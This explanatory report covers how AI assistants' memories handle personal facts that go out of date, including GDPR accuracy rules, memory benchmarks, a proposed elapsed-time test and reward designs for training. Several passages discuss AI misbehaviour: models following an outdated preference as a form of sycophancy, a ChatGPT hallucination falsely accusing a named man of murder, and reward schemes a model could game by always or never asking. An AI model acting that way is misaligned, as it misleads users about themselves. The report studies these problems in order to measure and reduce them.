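The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes the company responsible for the accuracy of the personal data it controls. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date". The company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for.

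Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement. Ines could use this right to replace "lives with her partner Sam", and she could argue that an undated entry is incomplete. Companies normally have one month to respond to a request. Google lets users submit one through its help centre or from the menu below a Gemini answer.

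The UK's version of the GDPR has the same accuracy principle. Guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, gives the example of someone who moves from London to Manchester. A record that they live in London becomes inaccurate, but a record that they once lived there remains accurate. The ICO's guidance for journalists, *Use accurate personal information*, applies the same reasoning to news archives, which remain accurate as long as it is clear that they are archives.

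By this reasoning, "In June 2025, Ines said that she lived with Sam" stays accurate after Sam leaves, but "Ines lives with Sam" does not. Supersession therefore fits the law well, provided the assistant clearly marks the old value as history. An old chat with a visible date is also easier to defend than a summary that repeats its contents in the present tense.

The law doesn't require companies to constantly check every fact. The ICO says it can be reasonable to rely on people to report a change of address, and sensible to ask them occasionally to update their details. It expects more effort when an error could have serious consequences, an approach similar to the expected-cost rule.

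A company must also respond to evidence that a fact has changed. If a letter comes back marked "not at this address", the ICO says the company should record that the address is no longer current, even if it doesn't know the new one. Ines's question about decorating her classroom similarly suggests that she may no longer work at the hospital. An assistant could respond in a comparable way by marking her hospital job as "unknown" or "needs verification", though the ICO's guidance doesn't discuss AI assistants.

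*Case Studies Accuracy*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a bank that knew a customer had moved but still sent mortgage letters to the old address, where the tenants opened them. The bank explained that its system allowed only one address per mortgage, but the two borrowers now lived apart. Staff had to handle such cases manually and sometimes made mistakes. An assistant with too few memory slots could fail in the same way, even after the user had clearly reported the change.

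### Inferred facts and model-written summaries

It is less clear how the accuracy principle applies to facts that an assistant infers. *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (Axios, 2025) describes a reporter who once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils. ChatGPT inferred a lasting dislike of lentils from that request and remembered it.

The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that personal data can include opinions and assessments about a person, so an inference stored under a user's account very probably counts. Deciding whether the inference is accurate is harder. The UK's ICO says a recorded opinion isn't inaccurate merely because the person disagrees with it or it later proves wrong, but the record must make clear that it is an opinion. An entry such as "User once asked for a meal plan without lentils" would avoid presenting an inference as fact, as "User dislikes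 lentils" does, and would also be more useful to the assistant.

The law is also unsettled on false statements that a model makes up in an answer. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that whether they count as personal data depends on whether they appear factual or fictional. It discusses a complaint that the privacy group NOYB filed after ChatGPT falsely stated that a named Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. Ireland's regulator is now handling the complaint. A false entry in a memory summary is probably an easier case, because the company stores it as information about a known user and uses it as fact.

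Even then, it is unclear what else a company must do after a user corrects a remembered fact. If Ines corrects a summary but the old chat remains, the system could repeat the error when it next rewrites the summary. She may have no right to change the chat, because it accurately records what she said, but the company might still have to stop its system from drawing the same false conclusion again. The GDPR also does not set a probability at which an old fact becomes too uncertain to present as current.

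On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced that it had been in contact with several global technology companies about AI agents and other personalised tools (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). According to *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026), the Council has also drafted guidelines that cover chatbot memory, with adoption planned for November 2026.

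### Who should keep the facts current

The argument for leaving corrections to users is that they know their own lives and should decide what an assistant treats as true about them. Woodward, a Google executive, suggests that users tell Gemini when it is wrong about something, such as a divorce. Some users also want to stop the system from rewriting what they have saved. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user wrote that they had relied on saved memories as fixed instructions and found the switch to a summary very disruptive.

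But users can review only what they see and remember to check. Participants in the two studies of donated memories had explicitly requested only about 4% of their ChatGPT entries, so most entries could be unfamiliar to them. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* criticises Claude for saving facts during a chat, which removes the pause at the end when a user might decide what to keep. Reviewing everything later is tedious. If Ines had 200 entries and spent ten seconds on each, she would need about 33 minutes, mostly to confirm facts that hadn't changed.

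The system can do much of this work with less effort than the user. It can record dates, notice conflicts and ask about a fact only when an answer depends on it. But it can also make mistakes that the user doesn't notice, particularly when it revises memory in the background, as ChatGPT does. The law makes the company responsible for accuracy, so the company can't leave everything to the user. It also fails in that duty if its system replaces true facts without telling the user.

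The assistant and the user should divide the work according to what each knows. The assistant can track the age of the hospital entry, but only Ines knows whether she still works there, so her answer should normally override the assistant's inference. The assistant should keep following explicit instructions, such as Illingworth's, until the user changes them, but it should mention an old instruction when it significantly affects a result.

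## Testing whether an assistant handles ageing facts well

An assistant can help keep facts current only if its developer can measure how well it does so. Suppose Ines mentions her new job at a primary school, and a month later the assistant drafts a loan application that names the hospital as her employer. The developer can't tell from this error alone whether the assistant never stored the new job, stored it but failed to retrieve it, or had both employers in its prompt and relied on the old one. If Ines had never mentioned the new job, the assistant could have avoided the mistake only by asking whether she still worked at the hospital.

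### What a test must separate

Each of these failures needs a different repair, so a test should check for them separately.

| Question | How to check |
|---|---|
| Did the assistant store the current fact? | Read the memory after the conversation |
| Did it retrieve the current fact? | Save the prompt and look for the fact there |
| Did the answer rely on the old fact? | Remove the old fact from the prompt and see whether the answer changes |
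| Should it have asked? | Compare the expected harm of a mistake with the cost of a question |

Systems can rank differently on retrieval and on the accuracy of their answers. When Wang and colleagues tested PACMI, their system of linked facts, it retrieved 83% of the current evidence and a competing system retrieved 88%, but PACMI made far fewer errors in its answers.

### Giving the latest value

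*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether assistants keep up with changes in a user's life, which none of the six earlier benchmarks in the paper's comparison did. It has 500 questions, each with its own chat history of about 115,000 tokens in the standard version and 1.5 million in a longer one. A model playing the user mentions each fact in passing, for example by asking about car insurance after buying a car.

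According to *MoM* (2026), 78 of the 500 questions are about updates. In one, the user mentions a family trip to Hawaii, later mentions a more recent trip to Paris, and then asks where the family went most recently.

Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2024 on 97 questions with much shorter histories. ChatGPT using GPT-4o answered 58% correctly, compared with 92% when GPT-4o read the whole history. ChatGPT scored 83% on the update questions.

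Recent scores vary widely. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) reported in August that two memory systems scored between 57% and 66% with smaller models. Mullick and Tüzün reported 75.2% in September, and *MemStrata* (2026) reported 95% in October. The teams used different models to answer the questions, so these figures don't show progress from month to month. Mullick and Tüzün kept the original judge and scoring instructions. They consider published scores incomparable because other teams have changed the judge and instructions.

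Even an overall score of 95% could hide many errors on updates. It leaves 25 wrong answers, and if all of them were about updates, the system would have answered only 68% of the update questions correctly. *MemStrata* warns that its score doesn't prove that errors from stale facts are gone. In Mullick and Tüzün's tests on 317 questions, their rules for ageing and replacing facts raised the overall score by 2.2 points but lowered the score on updates by 6.4 points.

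LongMemEval's judge also accepts an answer that gives old information alongside the updated value, so "You work at the hospital and at a primary school" could pass when the correct answer is the school. An assistant that asked Ines where she works would fail, because its reply wouldn't contain the answer. Unless a question needs particular dates, all the benchmark's chats take place in May 2023, so the old value is at most a few weeks older than the new one.

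### Penalising the outdated value

In April 2026, Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced Memora, a benchmark that lowers the score when an answer uses invalidated information. It simulates ten professionals over a week, a month and a quarter, with an average of 1,991 conversations per person in the longest version. Each question has a list of current information that the answer must include and a list of outdated information that it must leave out. The score is

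FAMA = max(0, MPA − λ(1 − FAA))

MPA is the share of required items that the answer includes, and FAA is the share of forbidden items that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of forbidden items divided by the total number of items on both lists.

Suppose a user has grown bored of Christopher Nolan's films and asks for a recommendation. The answer must reflect two current tastes and leave out Nolan. If it reflects both tastes but also recommends a Nolan film, MPA is 1, FAA is 0 and λ is 1/3, so the score is 0.67. If the answer had to reflect nine current tastes instead of two, the same mistake would leave a score of 0.9. The penalty for an outdated item therefore depends on how many current tastes the answer must reflect, not on how much harm the outdated item does.

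Uddin and colleagues tested six memory systems and four models that read the chat history directly. The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the three periods.

| Task | Models reading the history | Memory systems |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 22 | 40 |
| Recommending | 48 to 51 | 46 |
| Reasoning over several facts | 4 to 5 | 9 |

The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all the memory systems used GPT-4o-mini to write their answers, so current assistants may do much better.

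The penalty lowered the memory systems' scores by about 6 points per task over a week and 10 over a quarter, as their stores filled with outdated information. It also changed their ranking. In the month-long version, a system called Nemori ranked behind MemoryOS and A-Mem on required items alone but ahead of both after the penalty.

For the models that read the history directly, the penalty shrank over longer periods because much of the history no longer fitted in the prompt, so they lost both outdated and current information. A low rate of using outdated facts can therefore be a sign of forgetting, and testers should always report it together with the share of current facts that the assistant used.

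Most of Memora's low scores probably come from missing information. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 errors each in remembering, reasoning and recommending. Most of the remembering errors and all of the reasoning errors came from retrieving only part of the information needed, but outdated information caused 16 of the 25 recommendation errors.

### Choosing between old and new preferences

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tests what happens when the old and new versions of a user's preference conflict. It treats following the old preference as a form of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. In one example, a user who once disliked music theory later wants to study chord progressions and asks for learning resources. The benchmark records whether the answer is correct and, separately, whether it follows the outdated preference.

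When DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the whole conversation, it answered 78% of these questions correctly and followed the old preference in 16%. With seven memory systems, it followed the old preference in 22% to 49%.

Xiang and colleagues also recorded which memories each system had retrieved. When the small model Qwen3-8B used the memory product Mem0, 53% of answers were correct if Mem0 had retrieved only the new preference and 26% if it had retrieved both the old and new ones. The two groups contained different questions, so the old preference may not explain the whole difference. The memory system A-Mem retrieved both versions in 99% of cases, which would have earned it a nearly perfect score on a test of retrieval alone, but only 24% of the answers in those cases were correct.

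A test also needs cases in which the assistant should use its memory, as another of their experiments shows. They told DeepSeek to use preferences only when appropriate. When a preference conflicted with evidence and the model had the whole conversation, accuracy rose by about 32 points. On tasks that required a valid preference, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points across the set-ups they tried. Without those tasks, the test would have shown only the improvement.

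MemSyco-Bench also has gaps. Its conversations have only about ten turns, the user always reveals the new preference, and the scoring has no category for cases where the assistant is right to ask a question.

### Using an old fact as history

A scoring rule also has to distinguish relying on an old fact from mentioning it. PACMI's judge counts stale use when an answer relies on an old fact, or repeats it, as if it were current. It doesn't count an answer that corrects the old fact, mentions it only as a contrast or uses it to answer a question about the past. So if Ines asks for help with a CV, "Hospital nurse, 2019 to 2026" is acceptable, while "Currently a hospital nurse" is stale use.

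The judge scores correctness and stale use separately, which reveals problems that a single score would hide. The comparison system that overwrote its old memories answered 111 of 300 questions incorrectly, but only 8 of its answers involved stale use. A test that penalised every mention of an old value would have favoured this system because it had overwritten the old values.

The rule still misses some uses of outdated facts, because PACMI's judge checks only the facts that new information directly replaced. If an assistant recommended flats near the hospital without mentioning Ines's job there, the judge might miss that the advice depended on it. Testers could catch this by removing the job from the prompt and checking whether the recommendations changed.

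### Errors by model judges

Most of these benchmarks use language models to grade answers. On LongMemEval's update questions, the GPT-4o judge agreed with human experts on all 60 answers that Wu and colleagues checked. Memora takes a majority vote of three models, which agreed with people 88.3% of the time.

Even a fairly accurate judge can distort the measured rate of a rare error. Suppose an assistant relies on stale facts in 5% of its answers, and a judge is wrong 11.7% of the time, both for those answers and for the rest. The judge would flag stale use in 0.05 × 0.883 + 0.95 × 0.117 = 15.5% of answers, about three times the true rate. Testers should therefore have people check a sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it failed. PACMI's judge had no such check, and it came from the same model family as the model that wrote the answers, so it may have favoured those answers.

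A judge can also apply the wrong rule consistently. *EVA-Bench* (2026), which tests voice assistants, counts it as a fault when an assistant asks for information the user has already provided. That rule makes sense for a booking reference given two minutes earlier, but it would penalise a sensible question about an address given three years earlier.

A benchmark's answer key can cause similar problems. *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates* (2026) argues that tests should separate facts that have clearly changed from facts that a remark only casts doubt on. If both have the same label, a system earns points for deleting true facts because of a hint.

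### The limits of invented users

Invented users let researchers know exactly what changed and when, but their lives and wording can be unrealistic. Wu and colleagues found that models often mention dates too formally, and people edited about 70% of the conversations containing the facts needed to answer the test questions. In Memora's quarterly version, the average user's memory goes through about 430 updates and deletions, or nearly five a day. Many concern expenses, to-do lists and drafts, which do change often, but people rarely change jobs or move home.

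Uddin and colleagues expect systems that fail on their simulation to fail with real users too, because they regard it as easier than real life. That may not be true for facts that rarely change, since a system could lose track of 430 changes and still handle the two or three that Ines reports in a year. A good score wouldn't show that a system will do well with real users either, because Memora's users reliably tell the assistant about every change, while Ines may say nothing when Sam moves out.

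### Why silent expiry goes largely untested

Nearly all these tests include a later message that reveals the change. LongMemEval's user mentions Paris, Memora's user reports each update, and PACMI receives one new piece of evidence per case. STALE's changes are only implied, but Chao and colleagues still put the evidence in a later message. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, defines an updated fact as one that changes within the recorded conversations, which excludes facts that go out of date without any message showing it.

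*HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) assembles ten benchmarks and lists what a good memory system should do, including revising outdated information "as new evidence arrives". Only STALE and LongMemEval test this, and the list has no item for facts that become doubtful without new evidence. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found the same gap in six earlier benchmarks, including LongMemEval and Memora, none of which tested whether facts expire with time.

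Their own benchmark of 909 simulated lives does test this, by accepting only "Unknown" after a fact's expiry date. But the assistant isn't given this date, so if a job ends on day 400, "Unknown" is wrong on day 399 and right on day 401, although the assistant has learned nothing in between. The benchmark also gives no credit for asking the user, which is often the best response to an old fact. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* gives credit for asking, but it doesn't vary a fact's age while keeping everything else the same.

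### A proposed test that varies only the elapsed time

The following test is a proposal, and all its results are invented. It gives an assistant the same conversations, stored fact and request each time, and changes only how long ago the conversations took place.

In every version of the test, today's date is 5 December 2026 and the stored fact is "User works as a hospital nurse". The user stated the fact one week, six months or three years earlier. The conversations mention no seasons, prices or news, so they are plausible on all three dates. No later conversations are included, so the user has had no chance to mention a change. If the assistant's behaviour differs between the three versions over many repeated runs, the difference must come from the dates.

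The test combines each age of the fact with three requests: a joke about hospital coffee, a sleep plan and a loan application that names the employer. As before, asking a question counts as 1 unit of harm. A mistake counts as 1 in the joke, 10 in the sleep plan and 100 in the loan application. If 20% of people leave their jobs each year, the chance that the fact is still true is 0.996 after a week, 0.894 after six months and 0.512 after three years. The table shows the expected harm of using the fact silently and the behaviour that follows from it.

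| Request | One week | Six months | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 0.004: don't ask | 0.11: don't ask | 0.49: don't ask |
| Sleep plan | 0.04: don't ask | 1.1: either | 4.9: ask |
| Loan application | 0.4: don't ask | 11: ask | 49: ask |

A good assistant should therefore ask more often as the fact gets older and as the consequences of a mistake get more serious. It can also leave the fact out without asking. After three years, for example, it would do better to leave the hospital out of the joke. For the sleep plan, a conditional answer is as good as a question.

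Other facts would serve as controls. The assistant should never ask whether a date of birth is still correct, and it should stop treating a race as upcoming once its date has passed. In another version of the test, the prompt would contain no dates. The assistant would not know how old the fact was, so it should always ask before completing the loan application.

Running this test on a complete product requires control over its dates. Wu and colleagues tested ChatGPT by hand through its website, and they left out some questions about time because they couldn't keep chatting for months. A developer can avoid the wait by simulating dates. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mental health support, attached a simulated date to each memory so that the assistant could reason about elapsed time.

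### Scoring the proposed test

Each version of the test needs many invented users who look identical to the assistant but differ in whether they still have the job. After three years, about half of them would have left. Four measures then describe the assistant's behaviour:

- *Stale-use rate* = answers that rely on a false fact as current ÷ cases in which the fact is false
- *Needless-question rate* = questions asked when none was justified ÷ cases in which none was justified
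- *Missed-question rate* = cases in which a question was justified but the assistant relied on the fact without asking, checking or stating a condition ÷ cases in which a question was justified
- *Calibration error* = Σ (n_g/N) × |c_g − s_g|

In the last formula, *g* is an age group, n_g is the number of cases in it and N is the total number of cases. For each group, c_g is the assistant's average stated confidence that the facts are still true, and s_g is the share that are still true. Testers should ask for this confidence in a separate run, because asking could make the assistant more cautious.

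Whether a question is justified depends on what the assistant could know before asking. Asking about the loan application after three years is justified even if Ines replies that nothing has changed, and asking before the joke is unnecessary even if she turns out to have left.

Suppose the test has ten users for each age of the fact (one week, six months and three years), and each user makes two requests, the joke and the loan application. This gives 60 cases. All ten users still have the job after one week, nine after six months and five after three years, so the fact is false in 12 cases. A question is justified in 20 cases, the loan applications after six months and three years. The table compares four invented assistants and gives the confidence each one states at each age.

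| Assistant | Stale use | Needless questions | Missed questions | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 0 of 12 (0%) | 40 of 40 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.30 | 60 |
| Never asks, always uses the fact | 12 of 12 (100%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80%, 80%, 80% | 0.20 | 606 |
| Asks only after three years | 2 of 12 (17%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 100%, 95%, 40% | 0.05 | 121 |
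| Asks only when justified | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0 of 40 (0%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 99%, 88%, 55% | 0.03 | 26 |

Ranking by stale-use rate alone would put the assistant that always asks in first place and the one with the lowest total penalty in third. The third-place assistant's six stale uses are all in jokes, where they do little harm, and it has none in the loan applications. Testers should therefore report stale use separately for each level of stakes.

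The calibration formula groups cases by age because grouping them by stated confidence can hide errors. For example, the assistant that never asks always states 80% confidence, and 80% of the facts in the whole test are still true, so grouping by stated confidence would find no error. Grouping by age shows that the assistant is too doubtful about last week's facts and far too confident about those from three years ago.

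The total penalty depends on the mix of requests. Half of these cases are loan applications, so always asking has a much lower total than never asking. If fewer than about one request in 25 were a loan application and the rest were jokes, never asking would have the lower total. The total is therefore useful for comparing assistants on the same cases but doesn't predict their penalties in ordinary use. A real test would also need more than ten users per group and should include many facts and wordings.

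### What a study of real users would add

The proposed test assumes values for how often people leave their jobs, how much each mistake harms them and how much each question inconveniences them. A study that followed real users could measure all three. It could also measure how often people tell an assistant about a change, which determines how strongly their silence suggests that nothing has changed. Some users may also want limits on how long an assistant remembers a fact, whether or not it is still true. One user of an AI companion told Guo and colleagues that if the system had to remember a passing mood, "one week is enough".

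Researchers could recruit assistant users for a year and ask them every few months, in a separate survey, which of the assistant's stored facts about them were still true. The assistant must not see the replies, because it could use them to update the facts being tested. Reviewing the facts might also prompt participants to correct them in the assistant, so a comparison group should answer the survey only at the end. The study would observe about 200 job changes if 20% of 1,000 employed participants left their jobs during the year, but only about 25 separations if 5% of 500 couples separated.

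Privacy makes such a study difficult. Uddin and colleagues cite the need for consent, careful handling of private data and costly manual labelling as reasons for using simulated conversations. Because chats seldom reveal when a fact stopped being true, researchers would also have to ask about private events that people had chosen not to mention. Ines can agree to share her chat history, but it also contains information about Sam, who hasn't agreed. Ines might also leave the study when the relationship ends, and if other participants did the same, the results would underestimate how often facts about partners go out of date.

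The study could avoid collecting full conversations by having participants review their stored facts on their own devices and mark each one as true, false or private. The software would send the researchers only the kind of fact, its age and the mark, for example "relationship, eighteen months, false". This would be enough to estimate how quickly facts go out of date, but not to judge whether the assistant's answers relied on them. Some participants would have to share selected answers for that, and the researchers should let them remove any answer before sending it.

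## Training the behaviour

A developer whose assistant does badly on such tests can train three parts of it. The *memory writer* decides what to store after each conversation, so it should replace the hospital with the school once Ines mentions her new job. The *lifespan policy* sets how long to treat a fact as current without new information, which matters for her relationship with Sam. The *answering model* writes the reply and decides whether to rely on a fact or ask about it. A single model can do all three jobs, but it needs different training examples for each.

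Good retrieval does not make up for a weak answering model. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Turowski, 2026) showed this with two small models, which answered every question correctly when given four retrieved statements that included the current fact. When Turowski replaced one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the same fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated fact. A memory writer that removed every outdated statement would prevent these errors, but it can't recognise a fact that has expired without the user saying so. The answering model therefore also has to learn to recognise when a retrieved statement may be out of date.

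### Training the memory writer

*Supersede* (Patel, 2026) tested how well models keep changing facts up to date in their own notes, using LongMemEval's 78 questions about updates. A model read a user's conversations one at a time and rewrote its notes after each. It could not reread the conversations and had to answer the final question from notes of at most 300 characters.

In June 2026, Patel reported that GPT-5.4 answered 92% of the questions correctly when it could read the conversations and 77% when it had only its notes. Some errors came from losing the fact altogether. When the user asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, although the user had mentioned her move to the suburbs. Patel didn't include questions about facts that had stayed the same, so the 15-point gap may partly reflect how much any very short set of notes leaves out.

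Longer notes did not help in a smaller test with GPT-4.1 mini and 25 questions. The model answered 68% correctly when each question came with about two conversations and 28% when it came with about 48. Raising the limit on note length from 300 to about 7,150 characters left the score at 28%, because four answers became correct and four became wrong. With so few questions, the test could have missed a moderate improvement.

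Patel also concludes that a stronger model doesn't close the gap, but the results suggest that it does make the gap smaller. GPT-4.1 lost 27 points when it had to rely on notes, while GPT-5.4 lost 15.

To train models on this task, Patel proposes the reward

r = r_cur + λ r_stale

Here r_cur is 1 if the answer gives the current value and 0 otherwise, and r_stale is −1 if the answer gives an old value and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty. In one training conversation, the user settles in Chicago, later moves to Atlanta and then asks which city they live in. The table shows the rewards for several possible answers, with λ = 0.5 for illustration.

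| Answer | Reward for the current value only | Reward with the stale penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Atlanta" | 1 | 1 |
| "Chicago" | 0 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "Chicago or Atlanta" | 1 | 0.5 |
| "You moved from Chicago to Atlanta" | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the penalty, the model has no reason to prefer "I don't know" to the old city, and it can earn full marks by naming both cities. But the scoring program only checks whether the values appear in the text, so it would also penalise the last answer, which correctly mentions Chicago as the old city.

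Patel trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, using only the reward for the current value, so the run doesn't show whether the penalty helps. The training method was *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well.

GRPO has the model attempt each task several times, eight in this case, and compares the attempts. The *advantage* of an attempt is its reward minus the group's average. Suppose two of the eight attempts end with "Atlanta" and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the others −0.25. Training then makes the notes and answers in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to mark individual notes as good or bad, because attempts that replaced Chicago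 with Atlanta in the notes will succeed more often.

If all eight attempts at a task succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it. In Patel's run, the average reward on invented training conversations rose from 0.66 to 0.97, and training stopped automatically after ten consecutive batches in which every advantage was zero.

On LongMemEval's questions, which were not part of the training, the model's score rose from 7 of 78 correct (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This came from a single run, and chance could explain the gain. A standard paired test gives p = 0.03 if the model gained six correct answers and lost none, but p = 0.07 if it gained seven and lost one. The invented conversations stated each change plainly, as in "I moved again; I'm in Atlanta now", and Patel expects the model to learn more from longer conversations with less explicit changes.

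### Training the lifespan policy

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh trained a policy that sets a lifespan for each fact it stores, so the fact can expire without a later message. The facts about their 909 simulated users fall into five classes.

| Class | How long a fact holds | Share of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 90 days to ten years | 26% | A profession |
| Routine | 2 to 21 days, but it keeps recurring | 42% | A regular gym session |
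| Contested | Until the user revises it | 20% | A current project |
| Transient | 1 to 10 days | 7% | Today's lunch |
| One-off | 15 to 90 days | 4% | A short course of physiotherapy |

Their system stores facts in weights added to a small language model. A separate controller with 2 million parameters decides whether to store each fact, how many training steps to use (20 to 150) and how quickly the fact should fade. After Δt days, the stored weights have shrunk to exp(−Δt/τ) of their original size. The controller chooses τ from five values between 25 and 20,000 days, which give half-lives from 17 days to 38 years. These half-lives apply to the strength of the stored weights, not to the probability that the fact is still true.

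The controller learned by imitating an *oracle*, a program that was given how long each fact would stay valid and calculated the best way to store it. The controller had to make the same choices without that information. After the controller made a poor choice, the oracle calculated the next best choice from what the controller had actually stored. Without this adjustment, the final score fell from 0.56 to 0.49. Adding reinforcement learning afterwards changed the score by only about one point, presumably because the controller had already learned most of what it could from the oracle.

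These scores are *class-balanced accuracy*, the average accuracy across the five classes, which prevents the common routine facts from dominating. The trained controller's 0.56 is 86% of the oracle's 0.65. But the oracle's score is not an upper limit for memory systems in general, because the oracle had to use the same small store. A system that used a much larger model, kept facts as text and had access to their true lifespans scored 0.82.

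### Why the wording of a fact is not enough

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh also estimated that no model could explain more than about 36% of the variation in facts' stability from their wording alone (R² of 0.36). Their own predictor reached an R² of 0.22 on new sentences.

Much of the remaining variation came from differences between users. "User works as a hospital nurse" has the same wording whether the user has spent six years at one hospital or changes employer every few months, so a lifespan policy needs the user's history to tell the two cases apart.

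The 0.36 comes from simulated users whose lives the researchers designed to vary in this way. They also replaced specific words with placeholders, which could make "flu" and "type 1 diabetes" look alike. Real wording probably reveals more about how long a fact will last. Even with placeholders, removing the wording from the controller's input lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.47 in one version of the system, while removing the user's history lowered it only to 0.58.

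### Recall against abstention

The controller has to balance *recall* (giving a fact while it is valid) against *abstention* (answering "Unknown" after it has expired). When the system stored every fact with 20 training steps, it recalled 77% of valid transient facts and abstained on 22% of expired ones. With 80 steps, it recalled all the valid ones but never abstained. More training steps make the system more likely to recall today's lunch this evening, but also next month, when the fact has expired.

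Setting a separate lifespan for each fact reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it. With the trained controller, the system recalled 83% of valid transient facts and abstained on 35% of expired ones. For stable facts, it recalled only 34% of valid ones and abstained on 78% of expired ones, mainly because stable facts shared storage with later, short-lived facts and began to fade at the same rate. Giving long-lived facts some storage of their own raised recall to 75% but lowered abstention to 27%.

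An assistant with shared storage would usually forget Ines's job while she still had it. An assistant with separate storage would usually remember the job but keep saying she had it after she left. Neither study trained a model to ask the user instead.

### A proposed reward for the answering model

A developer could train the answering model with the following reward, which is a proposal. All the numbers in the example are invented.

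R = correct − *s* × stale − *n* × needless − *m* × missed

Each word equals 1 if the reply contains the thing it names (a correct answer, stale use, a needless question or a missed question) and 0 otherwise. The last three are defined as in the elapsed-time test. The letters *s*, *n* and *m* set the size of the penalties. A justified question earns 0, so it scores less than a correct answer but more than a mistake.

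Suppose the training set has 100 requests that involve a stored fact. In 80 of them, such as requests for jokes and recipes, the assistant has no good reason to ask whether the fact is still true, and the fact is false in 4. In the other 20, such as loan applications that rely on an old record of the user's employer, it does have good reason to ask, and the fact is false in 10.

- A model that always asks produces 80 needless questions and no answers, for a total reward of −80*n*.
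- A model that never asks gives 86 correct answers, with 14 stale uses and 20 missed questions, for a total of 86 − 14*s* − 20*m*.
- A model that asks only when justified gives 76 correct answers and has 4 stale uses, for a total of 76 − 4*s*.

| Penalties | Always asks | Never asks | Asks when justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 1, *n* = 1, *m* = 1 | −80 | **52** | **72** |
| *s* = 30, *n* = 0.1, *m* = 1 | **−8** | −354 | −44 |
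| *s* = 0.2, *n* = 1, *m* = 0.2 | −80 | **79.2** | 75.2 |

The model that asks when justified earns the most under equal penalties, but always asking earns the most under those in the second row. A developer might choose a stale penalty of 30 because mistakes about medicines are dangerous, but the same penalty would then apply to a joke about hospital coffee. The four harmless mistakes would incur 120 points in penalties, so the model would learn to ask before telling a joke.

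In the last row, never asking earns the most. Guessing that the old employer is still current gives 10 extra correct answers, which outweigh the small penalties for the wrong guesses. In this example, never asking beats asking when justified whenever *s* + 2*m* is less than 1.

The developer can avoid both results by making the stale penalty proportional to the harm. Suppose the penalty *s* is 0.2 for the 80 minor requests and 10 for the 20 serious ones, with *n* = 0.1 and *m* = 1. Then the model that always asks earns −8, the one that never asks earns −34.8, and the one that asks when justified earns 75.2.

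The penalty for missed questions also corrects for luck. In half of the serious cases, the old employer is still the right one, so a model that guesses without asking gets credit for a correct answer. The penalty reduces that credit because the model took too large a risk. To apply it, the developer needs to estimate how likely a remembered fact of that age is to still be true.

A conditional answer could count as correct if one of its alternatives fits the user. The reward would then need a small length penalty to discourage the model from adding alternatives to every reply.

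GRPO could use this reward only if the model sometimes asks without being trained to. If it asks in 5% of attempts, 66% of groups of eight will contain no question, so the model can't learn from those groups that asking is better. Even newer models rarely ask, so a developer would probably first have to train the model on written examples of good questions.

### Training pairs that differ only in a fact's age

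A model can learn how much the age of a remembered fact matters from pairs of training prompts that differ only in that age. In one proposed pair, both prompts contain "User works as a hospital nurse" and ask for help with a loan application. The better reply fills in the hospital as the employer if the user stated the fact a week ago, but asks whether the job is still current if the user stated it three years ago.

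The developer shows the model both replies with each prompt and trains it to prefer the better one. Each reply is better for one prompt and worse for the other, so the model can't choose correctly for both prompts by always preferring questions or always preferring direct answers.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's data also contains questions about the same fact before and after it expires. But these pairs would teach the model to ask the user about a fact that has become doubtful if the answer matters, not just to abstain.

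The dates in the pairs should vary. If every old fact dated from 2023, the model might learn to distrust facts from that year instead of working out how old each fact is. In some pairs, the developer should therefore keep the observation date the same and change today's date.

In some pairs, such as those about a date of birth or a joke, the better reply should be the same whether the remembered fact is new or old. Without these pairs, the model could learn to question every old fact. Other pairs could keep the fact's age the same and vary the user's history, for example six years with one employer or four employers in two years.

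The developer should choose the better reply using the expected-cost rule and leave out cases where asking and answering are about equally good. It should also keep some kinds of fact out of training, so that the elapsed-time test can show whether the model has learned a general skill.

### Written instructions compared with training

A developer can instead put an instruction in the prompt, such as "Before completing an official form, ask about any job the user last mentioned more than six months ago." Writing or changing the instruction takes minutes. But some models benefit more than others. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, a written policy clearly helped only one of four models.

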